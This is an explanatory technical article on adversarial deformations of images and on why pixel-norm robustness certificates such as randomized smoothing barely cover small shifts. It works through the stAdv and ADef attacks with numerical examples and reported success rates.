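# Adversarial Image Deformations and the Limits of Pixel-Norm Robustness Certificates

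## Pixel budgets, deformations and certificates: the basic terms

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "tabby cat" or "7". The network receives the picture as an array of numbers. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for the red, green and blue intensities, normally scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs), therefore has 150,528 numbers. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny, deliberate changes to these numbers can make an otherwise accurate deep network return the wrong label.

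Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat, and an attacker makes two altered copies. In the first, the attacker changes each of the 150,528 numbers that encode the image by a very small amount, so the copy looks like the original, perhaps with a faint grain. In the second, the attacker instead bends the picture slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, so that one ear sits a pixel further left and the whiskers half a pixel lower. A person would call both copies a cat. If the network labels either copy "dog", that copy is an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a model errs although a person would still give it the original label.

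NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term in nearly the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It requires only that the altered input be similar to the original and doesn't specify how to measure similarity. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version of the general case. Each image is surrounded by a set of images that people would accept as clean, and an attacker succeeds by finding one that the model gets wrong. This definition doesn't specify how the attacker makes the image, but most of the literature deals with added noise. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the first adversarial examples for deep networks, which were made by adding noise.

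### Adding values to pixels

An additive perturbation is a change of the form x + δ. Here x is the list of all pixel values, δ is a second list of the same length, and the attacker adds the two entry by entry. To keep δ small, one needs a single number for its size, and a norm supplies it. Two norms matter here:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δⱼ| over all entries j

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

Suppose an image has three grey pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), and an attacker adds δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0). The new image is (0.23, 0.46, 0.90). Its ℓ∞ distance from the original is 0.04, the largest change to any one pixel. Its ℓ2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, the straight-line distance.

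On a real image, the two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. If the attacker shifts all 150,528 numbers by 2/255, which a viewer will hardly notice, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is about 0.008 but the ℓ2 norm is about 3. Changing one blue value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms.

The pixel budget is the largest norm of δ that an attack may use. Image files usually store intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets every value change by up to eight steps. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) gives 1/10 to 3/10 as common budgets for MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and 2/255 for ImageNet. All the images within a budget of x form a ball around x. For images with only two pixels, this ball is a square in the ℓ∞ norm and a disc in the ℓ2 norm.

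Nobody knows how to compute whether a person would notice or care about a change to an image, so the norm serves as a proxy. It works reasonably well for faint noise.

### Moving the content of the picture

A deformation changes where things are. Its description is a displacement field τ, which gives each pixel of the new image an offset, and the new value at position u is

x^τ(u) = x(u + τ(u)), or in short x ∘ (id + τ).

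The pixel at u in the deformed image takes its value from position u + τ(u) in the original. Here id is the identity map, which leaves every position unchanged, so τ = 0 returns the original image. Other authors call τ a flow or a vector field.

The offset τ points from each pixel in the new image back to the place in the old image that supplies its value. If τ is one pixel to the left everywhere, each new pixel takes the value of its old left-hand neighbour, so the picture moves one pixel to the right. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) explains the practical reason for working backward in the case of perspective changes. Pushing old pixels forward leaves holes in some places and puts several pixels in the same place elsewhere, whereas reading backward gives every new pixel exactly one value.

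The place u + τ(u) seldom falls exactly on a pixel. Bilinear interpolation fills the gap by averaging the four pixels around it, each weighted by how near it is. Say the new pixel at column 10, row 20 has the offset (0.25, 0.5), so that its value comes from column 10.25, row 20.5. Let the four neighbours in the old image be:

| Old pixel (column, row) | Intensity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
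| (10, 20) | 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.075 |
| (11, 20) | 0.60 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.075 |
| (10, 21) | 0.40 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.150 |
| (11, 21) | 1.00 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.125 |

The new value is the sum of the products, 0.425. On a colour image, the same offset and weights apply to the red, green and blue values.

The weights in this rule are never negative and add up to 1, so the new value always lies between the smallest and largest of the four old ones. A deformed image therefore stays within the legal range from 0 to 1, whereas an additive attack has to check for this separately. The rule also has a slope, which is the rate at which the new value changes as the source point moves. If the source point in the example moves slightly further right, the new value rises at a rate of 0.5 per pixel, and the same calculation works at every pixel and in both directions. Jaderberg,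 Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, worked out these slopes to build a module with which a network could learn to straighten and crop its own inputs. Attackers can use the same slopes to find the direction in which to deform an image.

Any deformed image can be written as the original plus an additive change, δ = x^τ − x. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on cleaning attacked images, acknowledges this but notes that the norm of such a δ may be very large. In the example above, a displacement of just over half a pixel changed one intensity from 0.20 to 0.425, or about 57 steps out of 255.

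### The size of a deformation

If the norm of the pixel differences is a poor measure of a bend, one can measure the displacement field itself. Alaifari and colleagues take the length of the longest arrow in it:

‖τ‖_T = the largest ‖τ(u)‖₂ over all pixels u.

A T-norm of 1 means that no pixel takes its value from more than one pixel away. The norm is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how natural the deformed picture looks. A field that moves alternate pixels half a pixel left and half a pixel right, in a chessboard pattern, has a T-norm of only 0.5 but makes the picture visibly ragged. A shift of the whole picture by three pixels looks natural, although its T-norm is 3.

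The three-pixel shift and the chessboard field differ in smoothness. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) compares the offsets of adjacent pixels and caps the difference in either coordinate at a number γ. The three-pixel shift has a difference of 0, since all its offsets are identical, while the chessboard field has a difference of 1. A rotation by one degree about the centre of a 224 × 224 image moves the corners by about 2.75 pixels, but the offsets of adjacent pixels differ by less than 0.02. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) instead adds up the differences over the whole image and penalises the total. The cap is stricter in one respect, because a single large jump between adjacent offsets in an otherwise smooth field violates it but may add little to the total.

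The size of τ is only a proxy for what a person sees. Alaifari and colleagues note that two fields with different T-norms can produce exactly the same image. In a patch of uniform sky, for example, long and short displacements sample the same blue.

The remaining option is to measure a deformation by its parameters. In a parameterised deformation, a few numbers determine the whole displacement field, and one can bound those numbers directly, such as by allowing any rotation up to 10 degrees. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's limits in this way. Such a bound is natural for a user who knows how far a camera may tilt, but it does not correspond to a fixed displacement in pixels. A 10-degree rotation moves the corner of a 28 × 28 digit by about 3.3 pixels and the corner of a 224 × 224 photograph by about 27.

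### Counting the degrees of freedom

Families of deformation differ widely in how many numbers the attacker can choose. For a rotation, the attacker chooses only the angle θ. If a pixel has coordinates n and m measured from the centre, its offset has components n(cos θ − 1) − m sin θ and n sin θ + m(cos θ − 1), so θ determines the offsets of all 50,176 pixels. An affine deformation, which can be a shift, rotation, scaling, shear or any combination of these, has offset components an + bm + e and cn + dm + f, so the attacker chooses six numbers.

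Alfarra and colleagues go beyond these with deformations of intermediate flexibility, built from cosine waves. They write the horizontal offset as a weighted sum of k × k slow waves across the image, and the vertical offset as another such sum. The 2k² weights are the parameters. A small k allows only broad, gentle bends.

| Family of deformation | What the attacker chooses | Free numbers at 224 × 224 |
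|---|---|---|
| Rotation | one angle | 1 |
| Translation | a horizontal and a vertical shift | 2 |
| Affine | a, b, c, d, e, f | 6 |
| Projective (change of viewpoint on a flat scene) | positions of the four corners | 8 |
| Cosine basis, k × k | weights of the waves | 2k²: 8 for k = 2, 32 for k = 4 |
| Dense field | two offsets for every pixel | 2 × 224 × 224 = 100,352 |

At k = 224 the cosine basis also has 100,352 weights and can express any dense field. An additive perturbation of the same colour image has 150,528 free numbers, which is of the same order, while a rotation has only one, its angle. A tester can try every rotation from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of a tenth of a degree with 201 images. Trying every dense field in this way isn't feasible, so an attacker normally follows the gradient of the network's output instead.

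### Empirical and certified robustness

If the network labels all 201 rotated images correctly, that is useful evidence, but it may still make an error at one of the infinitely many angles between those tested. The distinction between empirical and certified robustness starts from this possibility.

A model is empirically robust to a set of changes if no attack tried so far has succeeded within that set. Empirical robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an error. This rate depends on how good the attack is, which in turn depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs to the model and observe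 its outputs. The most established way to improve empirical robustness is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, generated afresh during training, with their correct labels.

Defences that have only been tested empirically often fail against later attacks. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites two, defensive distillation and adversarial training against a simple one-step attack, that withstood the attacks of their day but were broken by stronger ones. NIST describes later cases in which one group of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another circumvented thirteen published defences by tailoring its attack to each one. Adversarial training with stronger attacks has held up better, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

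A certificate is a proof, for one input and one model, that no change within a specified set alters the prediction. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, state the problem in terms of a margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its score for a rival label. An attacker looks for an altered image in the set where some margin is negative. A certifier has to show that the minimum of every margin over the set is positive. The exact minimum is hard to compute for common networks (the problem is NP-complete), so most methods compute a lower bound instead. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one means either that an adversarial example exists or that the bound is too loose, and the method does not show which.

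Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the number of images that a model classifies both correctly and robustly, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose that a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, that the best attack finds errors on 20 of those 80, and that a certifier proves robustness for 45 of them. The true number is then between 45 and 60. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof can raise the lower one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated set. In this example it is 45 per cent.

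A certificate may hold with certainty or have a small, stated probability of failure. Randomised smoothing gives the second kind. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a certificate from how often the most common class is predicted. Alfarra and colleagues set the probability of failure at 0.001.

Either sort of certificate covers only its stated set. For a pixel-norm certificate, the set is a ball of additive perturbations, such as every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ below 0.5. For a deformation certificate, it is a set of displacement fields, such as all rotations up to 10 degrees, or all fields with a T-norm below δ₀ and neighbouring offsets that differ by at most γ. Two certified accuracies of 45 per cent, one for the ball and one for the rotations, therefore concern different collections of images, and comparing them requires knowing how far the collections overlap.

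## Why a small deformation is a large change in pixel norm

A pixel-norm certificate covers a deformation only if the additive change it produces, δ = x^τ − x, lies inside the certified ball. The size of δ depends on the image as well as the displacement. Moving a patch of clear sky by three pixels barely changes any pixel values, but moving the outline of a dark roof against that sky by half a pixel changes every pixel value along the outline.

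### Displacement times contrast

If the intensity changes at a steady rate between a pixel u and its source position u + τ(u), the deformation changes the pixel's value by the rate times the distance. An image has two such rates at each pixel, one to the right and one downward, and together they form the gradient ∇x(u). To first order, then,

x^τ(u) − x(u) ≈ ∇x(u) · τ(u) = (rate to the right × horizontal offset) + (rate downward × vertical offset).

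We can check the formula against the interpolation example in the previous section. The pixel had the value 0.20, its right-hand neighbour 0.60 and its lower neighbour 0.40, so the rates are 0.40 and 0.20 per pixel. For the offset (0.25, 0.5), the formula gives a change of 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. The true change was 0.225, and the remaining 0.025 comes from the diagonal neighbour, which the first-order formula omits.

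The pixel change is therefore large at edges, where the image has strong local contrast. Only movement across an edge changes the pixels, since sliding a straight edge along its own length leaves the image unchanged. Alaifari and colleagues use the same derivative in ADef, their small-deformation attack, which is why its displacement fields concentrate on edges.

Take a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1), and shift the picture one pixel to the left. One column of 224 pixels turns from black to white, and nothing else changes. The norms of the change are

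‖δ‖∞ = 1 and ‖δ‖₂ = √224 ≈ 15.

The ℓ∞ norm is at its maximum, although 99.6 per cent of the pixels are unchanged. An ℓ∞ limit that large would let an attacker replace the whole picture. In a colour image, the edge changes in all three channels, so the ℓ2 norm is √672 ≈ 26.

When the shift is a fraction s of a pixel, bilinear interpolation gives the column an intensity of s, so the change has an ℓ∞ norm of s and an ℓ2 norm of about 15s. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows a shift of up to about 0.03 pixel, and a budget of 2/255 allows up to about 0.008 pixel.

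Photographs rarely contain an edge this sharp and this long, but they contain many weaker ones. Suppose that the values of horizontally neighbouring pixels in a colour photograph differ by a root mean square of 0.05. Shifting the photograph horizontally by one pixel then changes its 150,528 numbers by the same root mean square, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.

The first-order relation fails once the displacement exceeds the width of the detail it moves. Shifting the black-and-white edge by four pixels instead of one only doubles the ℓ2 norm, to about 30, and leaves the ℓ∞ norm at 1. The pixel norm can even fall as the displacement grows. With stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps black and white everywhere and gives an ℓ2 norm of 224, while a two-pixel shift restores the original pattern except at the border.

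### The pixel changes that ADef produces

Alaifari and colleagues measured the pixel changes caused by successful ADef attacks on two small networks for MNIST digits and two standard networks for ImageNet photographs. The displacement column gives the T-norm.

| Network | Average longest displacement (pixels) | Average ℓ∞ pixel change | Common ℓ∞ budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 1.20 | 0.746 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
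| MNIST-B | 1.08 | 0.765 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.60 | 0.204 | 2/255 ≈ 0.008 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 0.56 | 0.188 | 2/255 ≈ 0.008 |

On ImageNet, the average change is 24 to 26 times the budget, even though the displacement is little more than half a pixel and the deformed photographs in the paper look unaltered. On MNIST, the average change is at least two and a half times the largest common budget. Moving a digit by a pixel changes its pixel values more because the digits are nearly pure black and white. The average pixel change divided by the average displacement is 0.6 to 0.7 per pixel for the digits and about a third for the photographs.

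That quotient is also stable as the displacements grow. In a second experiment on Inception-v3, Alaifari and colleagues smoothed the displacement field with wider and wider filters. The average longest displacement rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels and the average ℓ∞ change from 0.16 to 0.37, but the quotient stayed between 0.31 and 0.34, roughly as the first-order relation predicts. Smoother deformations, which tend to look more natural, therefore lie further outside the pixel budget than rough ones.

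### The Gaussian smoothing certificate

Certificates for large image networks usually rely on randomised smoothing because deterministic methods scale poorly (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the standard form of the guarantee.

Here the random alteration is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every number in the image. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network, the base classifier f, would choose most often over all such noisy copies. Let pA be the probability of that class and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ below

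R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable has a 99 per cent chance of falling below 2.33.

The guarantee holds because adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around x by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much.

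The proof asks how many votes the top class could lose in the worst case. A malicious designer of f, who had to keep the share pA at x, would place the errors wherever the move adds the most weight relative to what was there before. For two Gaussian clouds, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the top class on the near side. The share pA fixes the distance from x to this boundary at σΦ⁻¹(pA). Moving the cloud by δ shortens the distance by ‖δ‖₂, so the top class keeps at least the share

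Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). This upper bound equals the lower bound on the top class's share when ‖δ‖₂ = R. The argument doesn't depend on the network inside f, so the method works for networks of any size. The direction of δ doesn't matter either, because the Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction.

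With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. The noise added to a 224 × 224 greyscale image at this σ has an ℓ2 norm of about 112, nearly a hundred times the radius.

The certifier cannot compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it runs f on n noisy copies of the image and derives a lower bound on pA that holds with probability at least 1 − α. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the best available bound is α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8, so no image can receive a radius above roughly 3.8σ, however easy it is to classify (Cohen and colleagues round the figure to 4σ). For σ = 0.5, the maximum radius is about 1.9. With 10,000 copies, it is about 3.2σ, or 1.6.

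### How much movement fits inside the ball

Shifting the black-and-white edge by s pixels changes the image by about 15s in ℓ2 norm. The shifted image stays inside a ball of radius 1.16 around the original if s is below 1.16/15 ≈ 0.08 pixel. For a colour image the limit is about 0.045 pixel. If every noisy copy had received the same label, the greyscale limit would be 0.13 pixel.

Published radii on ImageNet are of this order. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images at radius 0.5 in 2019. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71 per cent by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. *DensePure* (2022) repeats the denoising several times and takes a vote, and reports the highest figures at the larger radii. Sun and colleagues let a second network choose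 σ for each image, so that one system can work at both small and large radii.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | *DensePure* | Sun and colleagues | Shift of the greyscale edge that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 77.8% | 60.6% | 0.03 pixel |
| 1.0 | 37% | 67.0% | 48.0% | 0.07 pixel |
| 1.5 | not given | 54.6% | 33.6% | 0.10 pixel |
| 2.0 | 19% | 42.2% | 17.0% | 0.13 pixel |
| 3.0 | 12% | 25.8% | not given | 0.20 pixel |

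The columns do not rank the methods, because the first two use the best σ for each radius, whereas Sun and colleagues use one system throughout. The last column matters most here. Six years of work have raised certified accuracy considerably, but at radius 3.0, where the best certified accuracy is about a quarter, the certificate still covers a deformation of only a fifth of a pixel.

More noise gives a larger radius but also obscures the image. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that labels 88.6 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When smoothed by the method of Carlini and colleagues, it correctly labelled 69.6 per cent of 250 test images at σ = 1 and 46.8 per cent at σ = 2. Their own best variant reached 48.0 per cent at σ = 2. At that noise level the sampling ceiling is 7.6, half of what a one-pixel shift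 of the greyscale edge requires. Covering that shift with 100,000 copies would take σ ≈ 3.9, a standard deviation almost four times the full range from black to white. At σ = 0.5, it would take around 10¹⁹⁷ copies.

Higher resolution does not help with this edge, because the certified radius and the ℓ2 norm of the deformation grow by the same factor. Cohen and colleagues observe that a larger image tolerates more noise before its content disappears, which allows a larger radius. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image yields a 56 × 56 image and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate about four times the σ, allowing four times the radius. A shift that moves the edge by one pixel at the lower resolution moves it by four at the higher one, and its ℓ2 norm rises from √56 ≈ 7.5 to √896 ≈ 30, which is also a factor of four.

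### Deformations inside and outside the ball

The certificate holds for every δ inside the ball, regardless of how an attacker made it. If the edge has a contrast of 0.05, as an outline in thick fog might, a one-pixel shift has an ℓ2 norm of 0.75, which is within the radius of 1.16, so the certificate covers it. Some of ADef's photographs may fall within such a ball too. Their average ℓ∞ change of 0.2 is far outside the usual ℓ∞ budgets but doesn't determine their ℓ2 norm, which also depends on how many pixels changed. Changing a hundred pixel values by 0.1 each gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, and changing ten thousand by the same amount gives 10.

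The certificate does not cover images outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier may label the shifted edge correctly or incorrectly. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any δ longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the same vote shares at x but makes the smoothed classifier give a different answer at x + δ. No tighter calculation from the vote shares alone can therefore extend the guarantee beyond the ball, even just in the directions that deformations take. A proof for larger movements needs other information, such as the votes on randomly displaced copies of the image. Alfarra and colleagues apply the same Gaussian formula to those votes.

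### Why a larger ℓ∞ ball is no remedy

If deformations lie outside the usual ball, enlarging the ball to include them does not work in the ℓ∞ norm, regardless of the smoothing or the quality of the network.

Every pixel value in an image lies between 0 and 1, so it is within 0.5 of 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn any image into the same uniform grey. Suppose a classifier correctly labels one photograph "cat" and another "dog", and both labels are certified at radius 0.5. The grey image is within that radius of both photographs, so the classifier would have to label it both "cat" and "dog", which is impossible.

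So at radius 0.5 no classifier can be both right and certified on images from two different classes. It can be right and certified on one class at most, which limits certified accuracy to 0.1 per cent on a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, such as ImageNet's. That is no better than guessing. A certificate needs this radius to cover even a half-pixel shift of a full-contrast edge, and the average ADef change on MNIST, about 0.75, is well above it.

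The average change on ImageNet is about 0.2, which is below the limit, so the grey image rules out a certificate of that radius only for some photographs, such as low-contrast ones. A photograph whose values all lie between 0.3 and 0.7 can be turned grey by changing each value by at most 0.2. More generally, two images with different labels a distance D apart can't both have certificates of radius D/2 or more.

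The same argument doesn't exclude an ℓ2 radius of 15, because the grey image can be as far as 112 from a 224 × 224 greyscale picture. But a ball of that radius contains many changes besides one-pixel shifts. For example, an attacker could repaint any 14 × 14 patch from black to white, which may remove a small object. A user who wants protection against slight bends would have to ask for protection against such repainting too.

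### The limits of smoothing for the ℓ∞ norm

Smoothing has difficulty certifying ℓ∞ radii even far below 0.5. The natural method is to convert an ℓ2 certificate. If each of d numbers changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 then becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.003, or about three quarters of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Even an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 converts to slightly less than 2/255.

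*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a different kind of noise would do better. The proof considers a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the numbers in the image. Independent noise partly cancels, so it changes the sum by about σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every number changes the sum by εd, and therefore overcomes the noise once ε is on the order of σ/√d. For large d, the sum of the independent noise terms is approximately Gaussian whatever their individual distribution, so changing the noise hardly helps.

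The bound covers any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each input coordinate. At σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it limits the certified ℓ∞ radius on the colour image to about 2.3/255. Uniform noise is worse than Gaussian noise because its certified radius shrinks as 1/d.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence. They showed that any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier must have a variance per pixel that grows in proportion to d. For the 224 × 224 colour image, we can use their formula to calculate the noise needed for the guarantee to hold whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than half of the votes. The noise must have a typical size of at least 0.6 per colour value for ε = 8/255, and at least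 3.9 for ε = 0.2, ADef's average change on ImageNet. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives related limits for norms in general. Smoothing replaces each image with a distribution of noisy copies, and it is useful only if distances between images correspond to statistical differences between their distributions. The norm's cotype, a geometric constant, limits how well any such replacement can preserve distances.

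The ℓ2 radius has no such dependence on d at a fixed σ, as Kumar and colleagues note. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) appears to contradict this, because it quotes a bound on the ℓ2 radius containing the factor 5/√d and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows. But the bound multiplies that factor by the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is close to σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the bound is about 5σ in any dimension.

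These ℓ∞ limits all concern the worst base classifier. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) exploit the structure of real images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each, 200 fixed patterns per colour channel reproduce an image with little error. A classifier that uses only those patterns ignores every change outside them, and the smoothing noise within them can be stronger for the same loss of accuracy. This raised accuracy on clean images from about 50 to about 65 per cent in one comparison at ℓ2 radius 1.0, with at least 35 per cent of images certified. For ℓ∞ changes, the factor lost in converting the radius from ℓ2 can fall from √d towards √r, where r is the number of patterns. With r = 200 and d = 1,024 in a single channel, the radius improves by a factor of at most 2.3.

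## Attacks that optimise a dense displacement field

With a dense displacement field, the attacker chooses two numbers for every pixel, or 100,352 for a 224 × 224 image. To find good values, the attacker needs to know how a small movement of each pixel changes the network's scores. By the chain rule, this is a product of two slopes:

D(u) = (effect of the value at u on the score) × ∇x(u).

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, gives the effect of each pixel's value on the score. The attacker computes ∇x from the image and multiplies it by this effect, adding up the products for the three channels if the image is in colour. D(u) is large where the network is sensitive to a pixel that lies on an edge in the image.

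Two white-box attacks from 2018 use this gradient. In stAdv, Xiao and colleagues pass it to a general-purpose solver, along with a penalty on rough fields. In ADef, Alaifari and colleagues use it to calculate the whole field directly in a few steps.

### stAdv

stAdv is a targeted attack, which means that the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and searches for a field that makes the network return it. The attack minimises

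L_adv(τ) + λ · L_flow(τ),

where L_adv measures how far the network is from returning t, L_flow measures how rough the field is, and λ sets the weight of roughness.

The label itself can't serve as L_adv, because it jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. Xiao and colleagues use the scores behind the label instead, in a form they adapted from an earlier additive attack:

L_adv = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, 0).

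Suppose a network scores a photograph 9 for "mountain bike", 6 for "tandem" and 2 for the target label, "goldfish". L_adv is then 7, and it falls as the "goldfish" score approaches the highest other score. Once "goldfish" leads, L_adv stays at 0 and only the roughness term can fall, so the solver smooths the field until "goldfish" is barely ahead.

The roughness term compares each pixel p with its immediate neighbours q:

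L_flow = Σₚ Σ_q √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²).

Δu and Δv are the horizontal and vertical offsets. If one pixel has the offset (0.3, 0.4) and its neighbour has none, the pair contributes 0.5 twice, because the sum includes the pair once from each side. The sum is the total variation of the field, a measure researchers first used to remove noise from images.

In each iteration, the attack resamples the image with the current field, using bilinear interpolation. It runs the network on the result, computes both terms, and traces the gradient back through the network and the interpolation to all the offsets. A solver called L-BFGS then updates the offsets together. Unlike plain gradient descent, which uses only the current slope, L-BFGS also estimates the curvature of the objective and uses it to set how far to move in each direction. A full table of curvatures for 100,352 offsets would have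 about ten billion entries, so L-BFGS approximates it from the last few gradients. It accepts a step only if the objective has fallen enough, and otherwise tries a shorter one.

Xiao and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in their main experiments. They also searched values between 0.0005 and 0.05 to find the mildest deformation that still worked.

### ADef

Alaifari and colleagues look for a small field that changes the label to any wrong one. For a rival label k, let g(τ) be the score of k minus the score of the correct label on the deformed image. At the start g(0) is negative, and the attack needs to raise it to zero or above. For small fields, g is nearly linear:

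g(τ) ≈ g(0) + Σ D(u) · τ(u), summed over all pixels u.

Here D is the product from the start of this section, computed for the difference between the two scores. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a single equation in 100,352 unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared offsets:

τ(u) = −g(0) · D(u) / Σ|D|².

Each pixel therefore moves in proportion to how much its movement helps.

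For example, suppose a row of four grey pixels has intensities 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and a classifier uses g = 2x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.15. Here g is −0.1, so the classifier labels the row correctly. The slope at each pixel is the difference from its right-hand neighbour.

| Pixel | Intensity | Slope | Effect of value on g | D | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
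| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squares of D add up to 0.2, so each offset is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 times D. Pixel 2 now takes its value from position 2.2, which is 0.14, and pixel 3 from position 2.9, which is 0.28. The new g is 0.28 − 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01. The linear formula predicted zero, but the step fell short because pixel 3 moved left, where the slope is only 0.2.

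ADef then repeats the calculation on the deformed signal. The second step adds offsets of about 0.023 and −0.017 and brings g to −0.002. The steps shrink as g approaches zero, so the attack can approach a tie without crossing it. When this happens, Alaifari and colleagues multiply the total field by an overshoot factor of 1.2 on MNIST and 1.1 on ImageNet. With a factor of 1.2, the total offsets in the example become 0.267 and −0.141, g rises to +0.021, and the label changes.

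In this solution, pixels 2 and 3 move in opposite directions. To get smoother fields, ADef applies a Gaussian filter, which averages each offset with those around it. If ADef filtered the finished field, the result would no longer satisfy the linear equation. ADef therefore filters D to get a new field α, filters α again, and multiplies the result by −g(0)/Σ|α|². The resulting field satisfies the equation exactly.

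With a filter of weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the offsets in the example become 0.25, 0.29, 0.07 and −0.07. The largest jump between neighbours falls from 0.3 to 0.21, but the longest offset grows from 0.2 to 0.29. Pixel 1 now moves too, although its value has no effect on g. A smooth field needs longer displacements for the same effect because it also has to move pixels that contribute nothing.

A real classifier has many rival labels, so at each step ADef can calculate a field for several of them and use the one with the smallest T-norm. Alaifari and colleagues considered all nine wrong labels on MNIST, but only the second most probable label on ImageNet. The attack needed about four to seven steps on average.

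### Success on undefended networks

Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image that the networks had classified correctly.

| Attack | Images | Network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | MNIST | three small networks | 99.95%, 99.98%, 100% |
| stAdv | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 99.56% |
| stAdv | CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet-34 | 98.84% |
| ADef | MNIST | MNIST-A | 99.85% |
| ADef | MNIST | MNIST-B | 99.51% |
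| ADef | ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 98.94% |
| ADef | ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 99.78% |

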